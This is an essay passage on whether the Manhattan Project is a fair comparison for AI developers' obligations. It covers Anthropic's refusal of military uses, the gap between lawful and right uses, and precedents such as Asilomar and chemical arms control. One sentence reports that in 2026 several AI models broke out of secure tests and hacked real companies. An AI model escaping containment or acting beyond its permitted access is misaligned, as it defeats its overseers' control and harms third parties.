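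This answer succeeds because the argument for elected control shows only that builders shouldn't decide how the government uses what it has. Luckey also needs to show that builders must supply the government. Wiblin's appeal to opinion polls is weaker. He cites a survey in which nearly twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to be able to restrict military use as wanted the military to use AI however it liked. But voters who want companies to have that power can elect a Congress that agrees with them, and Anthropic's right to refuse shouldn't depend on polls.

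Wiblin also answers a charge of hypocrisy from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Torenberg's firm, who said that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replies that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

Democracies have long accommodated conscientious refusal. The philosopher John Rawls used the term for refusing on moral grounds to obey a legal order, and distinguished it from civil disobedience, which is a public breach of the law meant to change the majority's mind. During the Second World War, the United States let thousands of conscientious objectors do civilian work instead of fighting. They did not stop the war or tell anyone else how to fight it. Anthropic's refusal was milder, since the company turned down a contract term and disobeyed no order. If Hegseth had used the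 Defense Production Act, the company would have had to comply, sue or break the law, and breaking the law would have needed a much stronger justification.

### A company's conscience as unelected power

Unlike a conscientious objector, who speaks for one person, the head of an AI company controls something that millions of people use. Gibbons compares such executives with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Many people dislike that arrangement. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in some other nuclear-armed countries, more than one person makes the decision.

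Her comparison is about releasing models, and it is apt there because one executive's decision can expose everybody to whatever criminals do with the result. Refusing a use is different because Amodei can try to keep Claude out of a weapon, but he can't launch one. A contractual limit works a little like a second key, since the prohibited use would need the company's agreement as well as the government's. People who want a second key for nuclear weapons should see some appeal in that, though they would presumably give the key to Congress or a senior official, not to a contractor who might change his mind or sell his company. Gibbons's worry is therefore a good argument for putting the limits into law, but a poor one for making companies drop them before a law exists.

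### Lawful uses that are wrong

The Department of War replied that it wanted Claude only for lawful uses, but a lawful use can still be wrong. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau helped the Army find the neighbourhoods of Japanese Americans, whom the Army then removed to camps. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in December 1944. In 1988 Congress apologised and compensated the survivors. A supplier would have been right to refuse to help sort those records, even though the use was lawful.

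People can also refuse for bad reasons. In 1957 soldiers escorted nine black pupils into a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas. A contractor who hated racial integration could have sincerely refused to supply those soldiers. Sincerity doesn't make a refusal right, and a government can't run an army if it must defer to every supplier's conscience. But it can tolerate refusals it thinks are mistaken as long as somebody else will do the work. This is the best reason for a right to refuse, because it doesn't depend on trusting the person who refuses.

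Amodei objected that the law on surveillance "has not yet caught up" with AI. The department offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that already restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Emil Michael, its negotiator, argued that people eventually have to "trust your military to do the right thing". Anthropic rejected the offer because the accompanying language would have let the department disregard the safeguards. Even without that language, a promise to obey existing law would not have addressed Amodei's complaint about the gap in it.

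Congress may have left the gap deliberately, though. Amodei notes that members of both parties oppose government purchases of Americans' personal data, but Congress has known about the practice for years and has not stopped it. A company that fills the gap by contract may be anticipating a future law, or it may be overriding Congress's choice not to act.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson saw only two possible outcomes. Anthropic would accept a subservient position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. Gruber (2026), who quotes him, objects that Congress was absent from the affair. He's right, and the obvious solution is to involve Congress. A company can present its limit as a stopgap and agree to reconsider it once Congress has voted on the question, much as Oppenheimer wanted nations to revisit their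 agreement within a year or two. If Congress then authorised the surveillance, the company could still decline to supply it, but not on the grounds that the law had not caught up.

### Refusing, restricting and disabling

Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates declining to supply a system from controlling its use after supply. The three views come out as follows:

| | Elected government decides | Builders keep responsibility | Builders only advise |
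|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | Yes, unless a law compels supply | Yes, and a duty if selling would mean complicity in a grave wrong | Yes, if the government can buy elsewhere |
| Selling with limits | Yes, if the government freely agrees | Yes, and a duty if serious misuse is likely | Yes for technical limits; legislators should set the rest |
| Disabling a system in use | No | Only to stop a grave wrong, after warnings fail | No |

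Refusing to sell is the easiest limit to defend. In 1995 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called on scientists in every country to stop work on new nuclear weapons and influence events by "withholding their skills". He did not propose interfering with weapons that governments already had. Nobody in Washington called it undemocratic when Anthropic cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a decision that Anthropic says meant giving up several hundred million dollars.

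The question is harder when there is only one supplier. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work, and a defence official said of Anthropic, "The problem for these guys is they are that good" (quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026)). If no other company could provide a vital defence, refusing to sell would amount to a veto. Those who put elected government first could then fairly ask Congress to compel the sale, with payment and a hearing in court. But such a law would be much easier to defend than one that compelled an engineer to design a weapon.

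A company that sells with limits has to get the buyer's consent, as Anthropic did in its early contracts, and the buyer has to know the limits in advance. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic's red lines concern "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions. That distinction is sound, but it fails if officers have to ask the company about particular cases. In December 2025 Michael asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude against missiles heading for the United States. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). The two sides later gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) starkly different accounts of a discussion about a missile strike. A written exception for missile defence would have prevented the argument.

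Selling to the government with limits on use has also become riskier. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. A supplier with moral objections might now keep them to itself, and the government would then know less about the product it was buying.

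Disabling a system already in use is the hardest step to justify. Anthropic had no means of doing it, but a company that runs a model on its own computers might. Rotblat approvingly quoted an oath of the European Physical Society, whose members promise to "endeavour to stop these developments" if others use their work to harm humanity. Taken alone, that promise could excuse sabotage, but Rotblat recommended disclosure. A company that installs a hidden switch deceives the buyer, and using the switch may kill soldiers who depend on the system. The company will also rarely know enough about the operation to be sure it is preventing a wrong.

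A company that keeps running a model keeps contributing to what the model does, so it has a stronger reason to stop than one that delivered a finished product and left. It can usually stop with notice. Wiblin says Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly, and Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the department moved to another provider. Giving notice would not help if officials were using the model to massacre civilians that day. Most people would then want the company to switch it off, but they would want the same of a soldier or technician who could, because anyone able to stop a massacre has a reason to do so, and having built the system adds little to that reason.

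## Where does the comparison fail?

Oppenheimer had no shareholders, sold nothing to the public and built a weapon that could not act by itself. AI developers work in very different conditions. Some of the differences weaken the obligations people draw from the Manhattan Project, and others strengthen them.

### Companies and investors

In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) asks whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. They clearly would not have, although private companies did much of the wartime building. Those companies worked under federal control, according to the film producer Marshall Herskovitz, whose point is reported in Berger's *Who should hold the keys?* (2026). DuPont, for example, built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, so it had little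 to lose if the government cancelled the work.

Tooze thinks the most important difference is financial. He writes that today's dangerous technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping AI development might crash it, and people whose pensions or jobs depend on the boom would lose money.

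Those losses can count against stopping, but promising investors a profit does not give a company the right to endanger strangers. A company that depends on investors also has an obligation that no wartime scientist had. If it says it would stop if its models became too dangerous, it should avoid debts that it can repay only by continuing.

Private funding gives AI developers more freedom to refuse the government than the Manhattan Project's scientists had. The Army paid for the bomb and owned it, so it had a strong claim to decide what happened to it. A company that raised its own capital owes the state much less, but it still owes something because AI grew out of decades of publicly funded research.

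AI founders keep the gains from a risk they impose on everyone else, so they have a stronger duty to pay for reducing it than the bomb's scientists had. Galloway makes a weaker complaint, that it is "obnoxious and unhelpful" for founders to voice concern about the danger after becoming billionaires. A late warning can still help.

The contrast would be weaker if the comparison were with the successors of the 1945 scientists. According to Matias's summary of Wilson's history, Cold War experts gained power and money by advising the government and arguing for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private.

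Many employees of frontier AI companies also have savings and could easily find other work, whereas the Army drafted Rossi Lomanitz when he lost his place on the bomb project. Fear for one's career is a worse excuse for staying silent when the likely penalty is a slightly lower-paid job. It is still a fair excuse for some people, such as foreign researchers on the usual American work visa, who have at most 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country. The other employers are often rival AI companies, and someone who moves to one hasn't done what Rotblat did, because Rotblat left weapons work altogether.

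### A product with many uses

Siegler, in *AI Am Become Death*, written during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, objects that a nuclear weapon has only one purpose, to destroy. Even the people who fear AI most accept that it has good uses. Galloway cites the Cleveland Clinic, where an AI system that detects sepsis helped cut deaths from the condition by 41 percent. He calculates that it could save more than 140,000 American lives a year if every hospital had it. The estimate assumes that other hospitals would do equally well and have nothing similar now, but even a fraction of those lives would be a great benefit.

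The duty to refuse the work altogether is weaker for AI than it was for the bomb. Lise Meitner could turn down work on the bomb without depriving any patient of treatment, whereas someone who refuses to work on any kind of AI may be holding back something valuable. AI's potential benefits do much less to justify building superintelligence, because uses such as detecting sepsis don't require it.

Selling to the public also creates duties for which Los Alamos, whose scientists had one customer, offers no model. Gibbons reports that two experts argued in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. She adds that the harm from AI comes after release, when people use the models for malicious purposes. A developer therefore has to consider criminals as well as political leaders, and should test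 what strangers could do with a model before releasing it and monitor for misuse afterwards.

Siegler also argues that anyone who calls AI a nuclear weapon should want the government to take over production, but he says nobody serious suggests this or wants to make AI work illegal. Both claims were soon out of date. By May 2026 economists were arguing for nationalising parts of the industry, and by September Senator Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. But Siegler is right that most people who compare AI to the bomb don't want everything that followed from the bomb.

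### Open debate

Szilard kept his objections inside official channels because the bomb was secret. AI developers seldom have that reason, since they can argue about their work in public. Voters and legislators who hear their warnings and do nothing are partly to blame for the result, unlike Americans who had never heard of the bomb in July 1945.

After Hiroshima, the danger that the atomic scientists were warning about was clear. People still disagree about whether AI is dangerous in the same way, so its developers owe the public evidence as well as warnings.

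An open debate may also be lopsided. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He says companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create technologies most people can't comprehend, and have presented technical advance as almost a law of nature. Journalists, he says, then assume that the people who make AI must know best. Ball thinks critics should challenge this framing rather than only argue about probabilities.

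The Manhattan Project suits that myth well, with its brilliant physicists and its air of inevitability. Ball is also right that skill in building a model doesn't make anyone an authority on the future of civilisation. But his own examples count against the idea that the industry invented the fear. They include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom built AI for a living, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. A claim can also be true even if a company gains from it. Ball's argument does support a stronger duty to let outsiders examine the evidence, and less deference to the builders' interpretation of it.

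### Copies and competitors

A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. The weights of an AI model are a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Once somebody has stolen or published the file, nobody can reliably recover or delete every copy.

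Oppenheimer's laboratory handed the bombs to an Army that kept them under guard. A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer correct them, monitor their use or withdraw them, and any limits on use bind only people willing to obey them. The duty to protect a model is therefore stronger than the comparable duty at Los Alamos, and the decision to publish its weights is graver than any comparable decision there.

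Copying also makes it harder to borrow the methods that governments use to control nuclear materials. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) reports that when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution to govern AI. Horowitz and Kahn think that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

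There is a good case that an agreement couldn't control finished models, because inspectors can't count copies as they count fuel rods. But training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so an agreement could cover the chips instead. Chips are harder to detect than uranium, which is radioactive, and controlling them would do little about a model that had already leaked.

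The Manhattan Project was also the only American programme of its kind, whereas several companies are building frontier models at once. Suppose that six companies each release a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each company would have to keep its own risk below about 0.17 percent. A company therefore can't judge its risk as if it were the only builder, and unlike Groves, it has a duty to coordinate with the others.

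AI development also has no agreed endpoint. The Trinity test on 16 July 1945 showed everyone present that the bomb worked. Many scientists had put off their moral objections until then, which was too late, but the test at least marked a definite time to raise them. AI companies release new models every few months and don't agree on what would count as superintelligence, so a developer who plans to raise moral objections once the technology exists may never find a clear time to do it.

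### A technology that may act on its own

Unlike a bomb, which goes off where somebody drops it, AI models can already take actions that nobody asked for. In 2026, for example, several developers' models broke out of secure tests and hacked into real companies.

When a model causes harm that no user intended, its developer bears more responsibility than the bomb's builders did. Oppenheimer could truthfully say that Truman and his officials had decided to bomb Hiroshima, but here nobody else's decision comes between the developer and the harm. Philosophers' questions about complicity then matter less, because the developer has released something dangerous, like a company that sells a car with faulty brakes, rather than contributed to somebody else's wrong.

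The argument for leaving everything to elected leaders is also weaker if an AI system's makers can't control it. Truman could reasonably claim the right to decide about a weapon he could control. A president has no special ability to control a system that its makers can't, and moving it from a company to the Army would not by itself make it safer. The government could still forbid anyone to build such a system, which is a better use of its authority.

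### No wartime enemy

In 1943 the United States was at war with Germany and Japan, and delaying the Manhattan Project could plausibly have led to more soldiers' deaths. The United States is not at war with China, which is a rival but also a major trading partner. So AI developers can't cite a wartime emergency to justify keeping secrets from the public or rushing past a safety test. They also have time to ask for laws. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of a nuclear policy podcast, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and more difficult than designing international frameworks.

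The difference isn't complete, because the United States was attacking Iran when the Department of War fell out with Anthropic. Siegler found it strange that officials were fighting one of their own technology companies then. A real war gives commanders a stronger claim to reliable tools, but this one doesn't support racing to build superintelligence, because Iran was not a serious competitor.

### How researchers use the comparison

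*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is the fullest survey of the comparison. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up their reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or regulation. The survey leaves out works that discussed the analogy without sufficiently engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular military uses of AI.

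That left 43 works. They deal with the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety rules within one country. Hatz found that they use the comparison in three ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike:

- To borrow concepts. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.
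- To learn what fails. One study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead.
- To make bold proposals respectable. Serious people once suggested that countries hand their atomic plants to an international authority, so researchers can propose something similar for AI without seeming absurd.

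Hatz argues that differences can even be useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself a lesson. A common example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an equivalent for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Most of the works Hatz reviewed on this idea stress its limits, including the agency's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring fast-changing software.

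Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would not keep key ideas from leaking. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research at the end. Developers who plan to do that research just before they build a very powerful system are relying on a lead they probably won't have.

The survey also records the researchers' doubts. There was only one Manhattan Project, nobody can rerun history without it, and the surviving records may be biased. AI is also changing so fast that a different part of nuclear history may be the most relevant by the time a study is published.

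Hatz excluded works that dismissed the analogy without studying a nuclear case. The 43 works therefore show what the comparison offers people who have decided to use it, but not how often it misleads others. Most of them are also about what governments and institutions should do. A diplomat can take an idea from a failed 1946 plan even if AI has little in common with uranium, but an argument that a researcher should resign because Rotblat did requires a closer similarity between their situations.

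### What has to match

Tallarita accepts that some things are different this time but finds that "some of the crucial dynamics are indeed the same". Defenders of the comparison can generalise this into the reply that an analogy has to match only in the respect the argument relies on. A whale and a lorry have hardly anything in common except size, but that is enough to conclude that neither will fit in a garage.

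AI's good uses support the defenders' reply that a difference between AI and the bomb can defeat one argument and leave another untouched. Szilard spoke out because he knew about a danger the public didn't. That reason still holds for employees who know of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, even if many hospitals use their company's other products. Meitner's reason, that she would have nothing to do with a bomb, does not apply to an ordinary language model, though it does apply to a weapon that runs on one.

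The reply is harder to defend when stopping would itself do harm. Rotblat left because the only need that had justified the work was gone. Suppose an AI company's leaders admit that their own reason for building has gone too, so that their case matches his in the respect the argument relies on. They could still object that stopping would ruin investors and put people out of work, which ending the bomb project would not have done. The analogy can therefore fail even when the reason for stopping is the same, if a new consideration outweighs that reason.

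Whether the economic harm of stopping outweighs the danger depends on who stops and how great the danger is. One researcher who resigns does the economy no noticeable harm, so Rotblat's conclusion still follows. A government that halted the whole industry would do a good deal of harm. A 10 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths, which is worse than any recession. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, and a long worldwide slump might well be worse than that. Disagreements over whether economic harm is a reason not to halt AI are often disagreements about the size of the danger.

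### Can a sound comparison still mislead?

An argument can pass this test and still leave people with a false picture. Tooze describes how uncertain people turn to history and arrive at a story with a reassuring ending that they don't quite state. When they compare AI to the nuclear arms race, they remember that governments managed the race and that the West won the Cold War. They talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

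Tooze's criticism fits officials who invoke the project for its speed and success, but it applies poorly to critics who cite Hiroshima as a warning. Even these critics can only cite disasters that humanity survived, because extinction would leave nobody to cite it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore poor evidence that people will manage a different danger equally well, and AI developers shouldn't treat it as a reason to relax their precautions.

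Gibbons thinks three parts of the comparison have had too little attention: who commands the technology, how people keep it safe, and what it means to call AI a Manhattan Project. She finds the comparison useful on the question of command because it draws attention to the power of individuals. She concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

The comparison is more doubtful for safety. Engineers want a nuclear weapon to work whenever the president orders it and never to explode otherwise. They can test it against a list of accidents, such as fires and plane crashes. Nobody can write such a list for a model that answers millions of people's requests. The word "project" is also misleading because it suggests a sponsor who ordered the work and can declare it finished, while no government ordered the AI race or can end it with a successful test.

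*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests even in countries that took no part in the war. This comparison draws AI developers' attention to harms that build up gradually, and to people abroad who can't vote for the government that is supposed to regulate the company.

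### Other precedents

*Analysis of key AI analogies*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, examines seven comparisons, from electricity to aliens, and warns that relying on any one of them leaves blind spots. Several other cases in the history of science bear on the obligations of people who build a technology.

Nuclear power stations are a closer comparison than the bomb. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants companies to release frontier models with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". A power station is a useful product that can cause terrible accidents, and its owner must satisfy a regulator before switching it on. The Manhattan Project offers no model for that duty, because the Army answered to no outside regulator.

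In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral calls nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy and prefers the Human Genome Project, the international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its leaders set aside part of the American budget for studying ethical and legal questions. Its main laboratories agreed to publish their data within 24 hours, and kept to this even while racing a private company, Celera. The project is an example of how scientists can share the benefits of a discovery, which the Manhattan Project had no reason to do. But publishing a gene sequence is much safer than publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

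Biologists also provide the best example of scientists who stopped before anything went wrong. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the risk. For instance, bacteria for the riskier experiments had to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US government turned the advice into rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the danger proved smaller than Berg had feared.

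Asilomar shows that a field can pause for months while it works out how to proceed, which nobody at Los Alamos tried. But the scientists at Asilomar set their own agenda, and it left out biological weapons. The public got a say the next year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a board of ordinary residents had studied them. The board recommended going ahead with extra safeguards.

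The biologists' pause would be harder to repeat in AI. The biologists mostly worked at universities, and their industry barely existed. Berg wrote in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late. AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017 and produced 23 principles, including one against cutting corners on safety in a race. Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed them, but the principles did not require anyone to pause.

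Chemists have had to deal with ordinary products that can become weapons, a problem the bomb's scientists mostly escaped. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink and to make mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so it covers even substances nobody has invented yet if they are made as weapons. American manufacturers lobbied for the treaty even though it requires chemical companies to declare certain products and admit inspectors. An AI law could likewise prohibit purposes, although inspectors will find it harder to recognise the purpose of a general model than that of a tank of chemicals. The treaty also came very late, since Germany had used chlorine gas at Ypres in 1915.

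A court has also ruled on what a chemical supplier owes when its customer is a government. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling thiodiglycol to Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which used it to make mustard gas. The fact that Iraqi officials had decided to use the gas did not excuse him. The judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he had known of any genocidal intent. A supplier might try to avoid conviction by never asking what a customer plans to do, so governments also tell exporters of such chemicals to check who is buying them and why.
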